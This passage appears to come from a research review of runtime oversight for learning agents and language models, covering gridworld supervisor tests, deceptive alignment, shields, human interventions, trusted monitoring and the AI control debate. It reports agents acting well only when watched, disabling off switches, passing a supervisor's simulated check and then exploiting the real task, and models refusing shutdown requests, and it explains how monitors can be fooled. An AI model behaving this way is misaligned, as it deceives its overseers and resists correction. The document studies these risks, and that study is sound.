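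The absent-supervisor environment has a shortcut to the goal. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is present. Both agents tested learned to take it only when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues compare this to diesel cars that ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test.

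The test may seem unfair, since the agents did exactly what their reward encouraged. Leike and colleagues reply that they chose such rewards deliberately, because real designers also leave things out. They suggest random inspections as one remedy, which would work if the agent could not tell when it was being inspected. For example, if the shortcut saved 6 steps, worth one point each, a 30-point penalty would on average outweigh the gain once the chance of a hidden inspection exceeded one in five.

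Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. In a third environment, the agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to a reward of 50, but afterward 90 percent of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning assumes that the agent will make the best choices later. With the Sarsa update, Rainbow learned to walk around the whisky.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or of the best policy, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that it depends instead on the objective the algorithm optimizes, and in particular on whether that objective counts the effects of the interruptions. Safe Sarsa, for example, learns about its own policy but still ignores interruptions.

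They also built an environment in which the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated copy. In either one, it can do the task properly or gain one extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before the agent may act in the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent loses 3 points.

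| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behavior in the supervised environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the real task and is caught |
| Safe Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the real task and is caught |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Exploits the simulated task, which has no supervisor |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the real task |

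The last algorithm searches for the policy that earns the most total reward. It found one that passed the supervisor's check and then exploited the real task, although the algorithm has no step for planning deception. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable here even though it earns less reward, because the supervisor can learn from its failures that the reward is flawed.

### A system that behaves well to avoid modification

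In all these tests, the researchers could explain the agent's behavior by its reward and its learning algorithm. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considered a trained system that pursues an objective of its own. Training selects a neural network for its results, and the network may get those results by searching for plans that score well on an internal objective that nobody chose directly. For example, if every door in a set of training mazes is red, a network trained to reach doors may instead learn to reach red things.

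Such a system might also come to represent the training objective accurately without adopting it. It would then do well in training only because doing badly would lead to changes in its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it:

1. The system's objective extends beyond the next training update.
2. The system can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective.
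3. The system expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

They illustrate the idea with a robot that runs for five episodes. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the robot only during the first two episodes. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, reaching B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can go to B in the other three.

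This works because the robot knows when training ends. If it could not tell the episodes apart, it would have to choose B with the same probability in each one until training changed it. Under the rules of the example, its best probability is a little over one half, which gives an average of only 1.1 visits to B. In about four runs out of five, it would also go to B during training, when its developers could see it. Hiding the end of training would therefore remove most of the benefit of deception. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could hide it in practice, because a deployed system meets new problems and may run longer and build up more memories than it did in training.

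Hubinger and colleagues give reasons for and against expecting training to produce a deceptive system. Once a system performs perfectly on the training objective, training puts little pressure on its internal objective to change, whatever that objective is. Many internal objectives also fit the training data, and most of them are not the intended one. On the other hand, a deceptive system has to do its task and also look for chances to stop cooperating. This takes extra computation, so training that favors efficiency may favor a system that has adopted the intended objective. They answer that the extra computation may be small on complex tasks.

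The condition that the objective must extend beyond the next update is harder to defend. The paper says it is unclear when training would encourage such an objective, though it might if actions in one episode had lasting effects on later ones. It describes the work as "still only speculative" and reports no experiments. The argument makes deceptive alignment a coherent possibility but gives no estimate of how likely it is.

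Even the possibility that an agent would behave well only to avoid interruption matters for runtime control, and it later became a reason to treat some language models as untrusted. A human blocker learns from the catastrophes an agent attempts, but such an agent would attempt none while it expected someone to stop it, so its clean record would not show that it was safe. A shield does not depend on the agent's record, but it protects only against the dangers included in its model.

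### Three ways past a checker

An agent may find a checker's errors by accident, as in the Road Runner failure that Saunders and colleagues reported. The agent does not need to represent the checker to do this. Correcting the checker removes the problem until the agent finds another error.

An agent may instead get more reward by avoiding interruption, as A2C did in the off-switch environment. Such an agent will learn to evade the checker even if the checker works perfectly. To prevent this, designers have to change the reward or the learning algorithm, or put the off switch where the agent cannot affect it.

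An agent that plans to avoid interruption uses a model of the checker to predict what will happen. It might evade the checker on its first attempt, without ever having been interrupted, and it might wait for a good opportunity. Tests that count past failures could miss it entirely. By 2019, researchers had observed the other two cases in experiments, but for this one they had only mathematical models and arguments.

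Behavior alone may not reveal which case applies. The policy that evolution strategies found in Langlois and Everitt's environment looks like a plan to deceive the supervisor, but it came from a search for higher reward. The same difficulty affects tests of current models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work, then had seven language models continue from the recordings, with a way to verify who had sent the requests. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 percent of the time. The highest rate for one model on one set was 11.7 percent.

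Some models doubted that the request was genuine, while others verified it and carried on because their work was unfinished. One model's refusal rate on the same set of tasks rose from 0 to 23 percent when it could not verify requests, so uncertainty about the sender probably explains some of the refusals. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons do not establish its underlying motivation.

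## Harder games and real robots, 2018 to 2026

Both 2017 methods were hard to use outside simple games because a Blocker required a lot of human labor and a shield needed a written model. Later researchers reduced both demands, usually by accepting a weaker guarantee.

### Corrections instead of vetoes

A person who takes over the controls shows the system what to do instead, whereas the system in the Atari experiments could learn from a block only that an action was unacceptable. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues used takeovers to teach a simulated drone to land within half a meter of the center of a small platform. Each participant first flew some landings, which a neural network learned to imitate. The network then flew the drone while the participant watched. Whenever it went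 wrong, the participant held down a trigger to take over. Each takeover added training examples, and the network kept updating during the session.

Four people took part. After 10 demonstrations and 10 supervised flights, the drone landed successfully in 90 percent of tests, compared with 76 percent after 20 demonstrations alone. Across all session lengths tested, the combined method used about 32 percent less human data. In the 20-flight sessions, each participant supplied about 1,575 control inputs, or two and a half minutes of steering at 10.5 inputs per second. Goecks and colleagues explain that demonstrations mostly follow stable paths, so they contain few examples of recovering from a bad position, which takeovers provide. Takeovers alone did worst because the network started by flying at random.

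This method has no Blocker. The person has to watch throughout training, and nothing checks the drone afterward, when it still misses about one landing in ten. Goecks's later dissertation, *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), added a stage of reinforcement learning after the demonstrations and takeovers, still with a simulated drone.

### Exploring danger in a learned model

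Saunders and colleagues had suggested using agents that learn a model of their environment. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues combined such a model with a Blocker in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019). They used two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and one with water around an island, which came from the tests by Leike and colleagues. The agent learned to predict the results of its actions, then planned by simulating random sequences of actions and taking the first step of the best one. A person blocked dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps before the Blocker took over. At the pace of the Pong experiment, 1,000 steps would take about 13 minutes. The successful runs gave a conventional learning agent a head start on the same task.

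| Catastrophes during training | Fire | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional agent | 162 | 188 |
| Conventional agent with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Agent with learned model | 49 | 100 |
| Agent with learned model and Blocker | 7 | 22 |

Prakash and colleagues credit part of the improvement to a better Blocker, trained on better data from the planning agent. Their figures support this only for false positives. On the island, after 1,000 steps of human labels, 81 percent of the actions their Blocker stopped were ones the human would have stopped, compared with 70 percent for a Blocker trained on data from a conventional agent. Averaged across the four amounts of training data in their table, their Blocker caught 98 percent of the dangerous actions and the other caught 98.5 percent, although they write that theirs caught more on average.

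As in Road Runner, the Blocker sometimes failed during training on the island. It had caught every dangerous action in its held-out test, but the agent still reached the water 22 times in training.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, moved the dangerous exploration out of the real environment altogether. Their agent saw a 3D arena in first person and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. They trained it as follows:

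1. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each while trying to stay safe. From these recordings, a network learned to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions.
2. The network generated videos of imagined runs, some of them dangerous. A contractor drew a curve for each video to rate every moment from −1 to 1, and a second network learned to predict the ratings.
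3. The system generated new runs that the second network rated very high or very low, and the contractor rated those too, which exposed the network's mistakes. All the rating took ten hours.
4. In the real arena, the agent imagined 128 random sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first half of the best one and then planned again.

Even in the best case, a conventional agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The new method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, and all of them happened to contractors as they collected the recordings. Its agent ate an average of two apples, while the conventional agent ate all three.

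In a second test, the distance between two movable blocks determined the reward signal. The conventional agent pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and barely attempted the task. Only Rahtz and colleagues' agent learned to collect apples in this test, although it sometimes bumped into the blocks in the smaller arenas.

This method took 170 hours of human work, far more than the 4.5 hours for Pong. But a careful agent doesn't increase the human work needed, because the system can generate dangerous scenes on request instead of waiting for the agent to attempt something dangerous. However, no separate checker can stop the agent in the real arena, so its safety there depends on two learned networks and on whether the contractor recognized the danger in the videos.

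### Takeovers on real robots

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in the real world, without a reward function. Each time a person takes over, the system assigns +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action they overrode. A version of Q-learning then spreads these values to the steps leading up to the takeover, so the robot also learns from periods when nobody intervened. Training took 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of human supervision.

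The delivery robot learned to travel along a corridor using only camera and depth images. In 20 trials of each kind, it stopped every time a person suddenly stepped in front of it, avoided a walking person 18 times and got past fixed obstacles 17 times. A network trained only to imitate a similar amount of human driving succeeded 12, 9 and 10 times respectively. The four-legged robot followed a person successfully in all 100 trials, including 20 with sharp turns of a kind that nobody had made during training. The imitating network failed all 20 of those.

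These results show how much a robot can learn from a few minutes of corrections, but they don't show that it can operate without the person. A robot that fails to avoid a walking person in 2 of 20 trials still needs someone ready to take over. Peng and colleagues measured success after training but did not report how many collisions happened during training.

In October 2026, *UniIntervene++* gave most of the decisions about when to intervene to a second learning agent. The researchers trained a robot arm to move a ring, insert a tube, plug in a USB connector, wipe a whiteboard and fold a towel. The second agent repeatedly chooses who controls the arm:

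- the robot's own policy, which is still learning;
- a controller that steers the arm back toward the path of a successful demonstration;
- a program that carries out steps written for the task, such as reopening the gripper and trying again.

The system learns which choice earns the most task reward, minus a penalty for using help. A helper that works well could keep the policy from ever practicing, so the system regularly makes the policy work alone for a while. It lengthens these periods if the policy keeps making progress.

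Training took 29 to 131 minutes per task. The arm then succeeded in 269 of 300 tests, compared with 251 for HIL-SERL, a method in which a human operator makes the corrections. People controlled the arm for 0.77 percent of the training steps, compared with 54 percent under HIL-SERL. In the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent as the policy improved.

The system saves less human work than the drop in human control suggests. On average, something other than the robot's policy was in control for 56 percent of the steps, so most of the help came from software that someone had to prepare. When the researchers removed the task program in two of the tasks, the success rate fell to zero. The 0.77 percent also leaves out the time a person spent watching, ready to stop the arm. Most human takeovers came early, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. The second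 agent's score has no separate term for danger, so the agent learns only to recognize when help raises that score.

### A limit on risk

The 2017 shield blocks an action if the environment could force a violation afterward, however unlikely that is. Almost every action near people, vehicles or other robots carries some risk, so a shield this strict may permit very few actions or be impossible to build. Later shields use a probabilistic model and block an action only if its risk is too high.

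*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to set the limit. Both start from p(a), the probability that the agent will break a rule within the next h steps if it takes action a and then makes the safest choices available.

- An absolute limit λ permits every action with p(a) ≤ λ. If there are none, the shield permits only the safest action.
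- A relative limit δ, between 0 and 1, permits every action with δ × p(a) ≤ p*, where p* is the lowest risk among the available actions.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction of three corridors and the shield looks 15 steps ahead. The collision risks below are invented.

| Junction | Left | Straight | Right | Permitted with λ = 1% | Permitted with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.5% | 0.8% | 4% | Left, straight | Left, straight |
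| Crowded | 20% | 30% | 60% | Left | Left, straight |

With δ = 0.5, the robot may take up to twice the lowest available risk. This relative limit is 1 percent at the quiet junction and 40 percent at the crowded one, so at the crowded junction the robot may go straight, at a risk of 30 percent. The absolute limit forces it to go left there, which still carries a 20 percent risk. If one corridor had no risk, the relative limit would be zero and the robot could take only that corridor.

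Unlike the 2017 proof, a risk limit does not rule out violations, even if the model is correct. Small risks also add up, so a robot that passes 100 junctions with an independent collision risk of 1 percent at each has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one collision. Because the shield checks only h steps ahead, it can also let the robot into a place where every later choice is dangerous. p(a) can understate the risk because it assumes that the agent will make the safest choices later, which the shield does not require.

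### Shields computed during operation

Earlier probabilistic shields worked out the risk of every action in every state before the agent started. Könighofer and colleagues cite one that took about six hours to compute for a look-ahead of ten steps. Their shield works out the risks only for the next decision, while the agent is on its way there. It can therefore handle environments that are too large to analyze in full or that change over time.

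They tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake collects apples and tries not to crash. The snakes choose a direction only at crossings, so the shield can calculate while the snake moves along a corridor. Looking 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps, and looking almost 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average and could take minutes. The method is not guaranteed to finish in time, so it is suitable only if the agent can safely wait.

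A simple learning agent trained and tested with the shield won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without it won 54. The researchers then trained neural-network agents that earned rewards for risky attempts to cut off the other snake, and tested each one with and without the shield.

| How the agent trained | Wins in 1,000 games without the shield | Wins in 1,000 games with the shield |
|---|---|---|
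| Without a shield | 870 | 913 |
| With a shield | 698 | 906 |
| With a shield and a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

Agents that trained behind a shield played worst once the shield was removed. They had never crashed in training, so they had not learned what leads to a crash. Penalizing them for each blocked action only partly made up for this.

### Uncertain states and learned models

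The original shield also requires the current state to be known. Under partial observation, when sensors leave the state uncertain, a shield can track every state that fits the observations and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. In the water tank, for example, if the gauge could be off by 1 liter in either direction, the lowest reading at which the valve may close would rise from 4 liters to 5.

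This preserves the guarantee as long as the true state is among those the shield tracks, but gives the agent less freedom. With very poor sensors, there may be no action that is safe in all of those states. If the gauge failed completely while the valve was open, for example, the tank might be almost full and the valve would need to close, or it might be almost empty and the valve would need to stay open.

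If nobody can write a model, the agent can learn one. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, applied this idea to Atari games with a learned world model, a network that predicts how the game will continue. Giacobbe and colleagues used the game emulator instead, which is always accurate but has no equivalent outside a simulation.

A learned model weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a checker simulates 100 futures after an action and none contains a violation. If the model is accurate, the risk is below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But if a danger was absent from the model's training data, it may also be missing from all 100 futures, and simulating more will not help.

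### Shields that adapt

A shield for an uncertain environment can also start out cautious and relax as it gathers evidence. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes a model with unknown quantities and proves, with the help of software, that the shield is safe whenever its limits on those quantities are correct. During operation, the shield uses measurements to narrow the limits.

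One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. A train moving at speed v that slows down at rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. Suppose it travels at 20 meters per second and its brakes can slow it by 1 meter per second every second, but a downhill slope could take away up to half of that. The shield must then allow 20²/(2 × 0.5), or 400 meters. If measurements show that the slope takes away at most a tenth, 222 meters is enough, and the train can brake later.

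Because measurements are noisy, any limit based on them could be wrong. The shield therefore has a safety budget, the total probability of failure its designers will accept. Each new limit uses some of the budget, and once it is gone, the shield keeps its current limits. Averaging measurements makes better use of the budget, since 100 independent readings reduce the allowance for noise to a tenth. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of any violation during the whole run is no greater than the budget, which is a stronger guarantee than a risk limit for the next few steps.

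The proof holds only if the real environment fits the expert's model for some value of the unknowns and the designers know how noisy the measurements are. The agent also must not choose measurements by their results, because it could then keep only those that suggest the track is flat. The shield prevents this by hiding the readings from the agent.

In simulated tests, neither the adaptive shields nor fixed versions of them allowed a single crash. The adaptive shields cost much less in performance:

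| Task | Reward without a shield | Reward with a fixed shield | Reward with an adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

The robot with the fixed shield could never cross the river, because its shield could not take in information about where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to switch on its lamp near the water and move along the bank until it saw the bridge.

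### Why robots suited these methods

Collisions and falls are easy to see, and there is often some warning before they happen, so an operator can tell when to step in without knowing anything about the robot's software. A shield can often calculate when to step in from a few equations of motion, as in the train example.

Robots also have few actions to check. Peng and colleagues' mobile robots needed only a forward speed and a turning speed, and Goecks and colleagues' drone needed four joystick commands. A person can use the same controls to supply a better action. The mobile robots received a new command five times per second, which left the operator just enough time to react.

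Some physical tasks lack these advantages. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The change from safe to unsafe is almost instant, so nobody could take over in time. They suggest training with plastic cups first, in the hope that the robot will treat porcelain the same way. They also point out that few people can fly a helicopter well enough to provide safe examples.

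None of these experiments tested a robot that was trying to get around its overseer. The operator of a mobile robot could see nearly everything that mattered, so the robot's easiest way to avoid a takeover was to drive well. But Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems could tamper with their own reward in ways that humans do not recognize.

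## Language models, from filters to suspicion of the model, 2021 to 2026

The checkers described so far judged game screens, grid positions or a robot's movements. A language model produces text, so its checker has to judge what the text means. Nobody knows how to write the model a shield would need for that, but a learned classifier can work with both text and images. Blocking is also easier with text than in games or robotics, because the language model can write another sentence and no carefully chosen substitute is needed.

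*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, lists what a checker can read besides the finished text: the user's request, the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When a check finds a problem, the company running the model can filter the output, flag the activity or shut the system down.

### The injury classifier

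In 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set out to build a text filter that would almost never fail. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the result. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce a physical injury to a character. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the first model wrote another.

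As in the Atari experiments, the researchers decided what would count as a catastrophe. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognize them. Contractors labeled the classifier's training examples, about 166,000 at the start. In a random sample, only one proposed sentence in 41 described an injury, so most labels would have gone to harmless text. The researchers instead picked story passages that were more likely to lead to an injury, which raised the share of injuries in the training data to one in ten.

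They then looked for the lowest threshold that did not make the stories noticeably worse, and settled on a score of around 0.2 percent. The classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences at that threshold, but raters still preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The main drawback was extra computation, since the system discarded 50 to 60 percent of the sentences it generated and so needed, on average, two or more attempts for each one it kept.

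The researchers used adversarial training to make the classifier more reliable. Contractors searched for descriptions of injury that it wrongly allowed, and the researchers added these failures to its training data.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious examples missed, of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless examples blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
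| The same, with software assistance | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

After adversarial training, failures were harder to find on purpose, but the number of misses in the random sample did not change. That sample was too small to show an improvement. If adversarial training had halved the true failure rate, the expected number of misses would have been one instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had labeled 100,033 examples to find these two misses. At the same rate, the filter would let through about 20 injurious sentences in every million proposed, which is very good for a filter but well short of perfect.

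Four months later, Ziegler (2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had fallen "well short" of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. The classifier still passed some blatant descriptions of injury. With an ordinary threshold of 50 percent, it rated more than 99 percent of the contractors' held-out examples as harmless, although most such examples were injurious. Its earlier performance had evidently depended largely on the very low threshold. Ziegler did not think the project proved that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could explain the results.

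The same post points out that these were failures of ability. A classifier that does not understand that a sentence describes an injury will let it through even if it is "trying its best", and a larger model would probably do better. The team worried most about a different kind of failure, such as an AI system hacking the data center it runs in and feeding its operators false information. Only a very capable system could do that, and such a system would also be able to refrain from it. Ziegler therefore proposed studying tasks in which a model causes harm through competence rather than misunderstanding.

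### Critiques written by a model

The injury classifier depended on people who could tell whether a sentence was injurious. They may find it harder to judge a long report or a complicated program. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a language model could help by pointing out flaws. William Saunders, the first author, was also first author of *Trial without Error* and one of the two people who watched the Atari games for it.

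A team at the AI company OpenAI trained models to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. People then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. People found 27 percent of these flaws alone and 45 percent with critiques. The writers judged 71 percent of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent of the unassisted ones, so the help did not merely lead people to accept bad criticisms.

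The critiques also raised the share of the model's own summaries in which people found something to criticize, from 54 percent to 78 percent.

This experiment by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested a way of evaluating work, mainly so that people could give better feedback during training, and it did not block any actions. It matters for runtime control because it put a model between people and the work they had to judge. Even with the model's help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. There were also signs that models could detect flaws they did not describe, and this gap did not clearly shrink as the models got larger.

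In these tests the same model wrote the critiques and many of the summaries. One advantage was that the critic had all the information the author had. But the arrangement assumes that the model has no reason to conceal a flaw. A model that deliberately hid a flaw in its summary might well leave it out of its critique.

### Assuming the worst about the model

From late 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and others at Redwood Research proposed dropping that assumption. Their central demand, quoted in Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), was that AI companies' safety measures should "prevent unacceptably bad outcomes, even if the AIs are misaligned" and even if the AIs try to get around those measures. A misaligned model has aims that conflict with those of its developers. The Redwood researchers thought companies could meet this standard without fundamental breakthroughs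 for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, though not necessarily for much stronger ones.

The risk of deliberate harm is the probability that a model is working against its developers, multiplied by the probability that the safeguards fail if it is. If the first probability is somewhere between 1 and 50 percent and the second is 4 percent, the risk is between 0.04 and 2 percent. Someone who assumes the worst sets the first probability to 100 percent and gets a risk of at most 4 percent, without having to settle what the model's aims are.

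That is an advantage because a model's aims are hard to establish. A deceptively aligned model would behave well precisely when its developers tested it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy.

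Safeguards are easier to test, because researchers can have a person or another model play the part of a hostile model and count how often the safeguards fail. But the 4 percent in the example would depend on how well that person or model played the part, and the true figure could be much higher if the real model were more capable.

Parts of this approach were old. The guarantees of Simplex and the 2017 shields held whatever the main controller or agent did, and S3A allowed for malware. The newer work treated the language model itself as a possible adversary. The older guarantees, however, relied on a model of the environment, and nobody has a complete one for an agent that writes programs or reads email.

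The Redwood researchers called their subject "AI control", which can be confused with the older engineering sense of "control". Manheim and Homewood count only part of that subject as control. They classify red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary, as oversight. Their own definition of control also covers simpler systems and more ordinary failures. They think it is far from clear that anyone can robustly control the most advanced AI systems.

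Some companies have since added a similar concern to their policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes the safety frameworks of a dozen AI developers. Google DeepMind's framework lists misalignment as a risk separate from misuse, and xAI's and Naver's include loss of control. Listing a risk does not show how well a company protects against it, and according to the report, outside checks on compliance remain limited.

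### People who link the periods

The injury classifier closely resembles the Blocker, including in its very low threshold. But Ziegler and colleagues do not cite *Trial without Error*, and the resemblance alone does not show that the classifier was based on the Blocker.

They do cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that named safe exploration as a research problem. Paul Christiano, one of its authors, first proposed the injury project. The 2022 paper on critiques also cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as its source for the problem of supervising work that people cannot easily judge. Saunders's co-authors on the critiques paper include Jan Leike, who led the work on *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

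The injury classifier is more directly connected to the later work on untrusted models. Shlegeris co-authored the classifier paper, Greenblatt commented on a draft, and both worked at Redwood when they started working from the new premise. Jonathan Uesato, the first author of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, also commented on the draft.

The Singapore Consensus cites both groups in a single paragraph on how weaker systems might oversee stronger ones. It cites a 2019 paper led by Owain Evans, a co-author of *Trial without Error*, for the idea of giving the weaker overseer more computing resources. It cites the 2023 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues for the idea of using people and weaker trusted systems to monitor an untrusted system. These links show that some of the same people worked on oversight before and after the change of premise, but not that anyone derived the later methods from the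 Blocker.

### Trusted monitoring

If the most capable model might be hostile, something else has to check its work, and people are too slow and too few to check all of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of chat services with millions of users, and also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system more than it deserves. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model therefore reads the untrusted model's work first and refers the most suspicious cases to people.

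Suppose, using invented figures, that an untrusted model completes 2,000 programming tasks a day and people have time to review 20. If they choose at random, they have a 1 percent chance of seeing any particular task. Suppose instead that a trusted model scores every task for suspicion and sends them the top 20, and that 60 percent of harmful tasks rank among those 20. If reviewers always recognize harm when they see it, they catch a single attempt 60 percent of the time. Five separate attempts would all escape notice only about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). This kind of monitoring is therefore much better at exposing a model that causes harm repeatedly than at preventing a single disaster, particularly if the review comes after the action has taken effect.

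Trusted monitoring sets its threshold by how much human time is available, whereas the Atari researchers set theirs by how freely the agent could still play. Trusted monitoring also involves people for longer, keeping them available for as long as the untrusted model is working.

A monitor that is both trustworthy and capable enough is hard to find. Developers usually have the best grounds for trusting a model that is too weak to plan or carry out a deception, but that weakness also limits how well it can understand a stronger model's work. A more capable monitor would understand more, but developers may be no surer of its aims than they are of the aims of the model it checks.

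Simplex largely avoided this problem because keeping a machine within safe limits is simpler than operating it well. Some rules for language models are equally simple, such as a ban on deleting certain files. But to judge whether a long program contains a deliberate flaw, a monitor may need almost as much skill as the programmer. The critique experiments give some evidence of this. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced summaries that were harder to criticize, so a critic that stayed the same size would have fallen behind as the models writing the summaries grew. None of those models was known to be hiding anything, and concealment would presumably make the critic's task even harder.

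In practice, developers often choose the more capable monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced available, to monitor another. The Singapore Consensus notes that companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and calls it a core research gap that nobody has verified the aims of AI overseers.

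Combining several imperfect checks can ease the dilemma. If three checks each miss 20 percent of harmful actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8 percent of harmful actions get past all three. But their mistakes may well be related, especially if similar models do the checking or a hostile model looks for actions that all the checks would pass. The Singapore Consensus lists estimating the reliability of such combinations as a research topic.

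It also describes a proposal for a capable monitor that would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. The monitor would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action violates any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if that probability was too high. This is much like the later shields with a limit on risk, except that the monitor would have to learn its model of the world. The proposal would escape the dilemma only if developers could build a highly capable system that had no goals and confirm that it had none.

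Designers often penalized earlier agents for each blocked action, but doing this with language models can make the monitor less useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training a system on a monitor's scores can make the monitor unreliable. The system may learn to produce work that the monitor rates as safe, including a harmless-looking chain of thought, without becoming any safer. The Road Runner agent exploited the Blocker in a similar way.

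In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that frontier models are losing many of the properties that make oversight possible, in some cases faster than expected.

### Is this the main risk?

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, accepted that early powerful AI might deceive its developers but argued that this is only a small part of the danger. He thought the greatest risk comes from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, the first powerful systems matter mainly because companies will ask them how to make superintelligence safe.

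Those systems could fail at this without any bad intentions. Wentworth expects them to produce what he calls "slop", work that looks right at first glance but is wrong. A company can't safely build a superintelligence just to test a safety proposal, so it may adopt a flawed proposal and discover the mistake too late. Many researchers put the chance of disaster from AI between 2 and 20 percent because they think that is how likely early systems are to deceive people successfully. Wentworth finds this range sensible for deception but thinks most of the risk comes from other sources.

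Runtime control would do little about slop. A flawed research proposal does harm only when people act on it after the model submits it, and a monitor could flag it only by recognizing an error that the experts had missed. Model-written critiques come closer to addressing the problem, but Wentworth expects that an AI system asked to find fault with its own proposal may produce arguments that satisfy the researchers and still contain fatal gaps. People missed some planted flaws even with help from critiques, which gives this worry some support, though that experiment used summaries and 2022 models.

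Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control research reasonably well, but had not shown that it deserved less than, say, 20 percent of the effort spent on AI safety. He thought that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was valuable in almost any scenario. He also counted getting useful research out of models that are trying to withhold it as part of control research, and acknowledged that he had not estimated in detail how much all this would reduce the risk. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects deception by early systems to be unlikely or comparatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

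One reader feared that if control prevented small disasters, people might not become alarmed enough to take larger ones seriously. Someone replied that the same could be said of any successful safety research, and that monitoring might catch a model misbehaving and so provide evidence of the danger. Another reader objected that companies would use controlled models to build superintelligence sooner. The Singapore Consensus similarly cautions that developers could use methods for overseeing highly capable systems to build AI that people can no longer monitor reliably.

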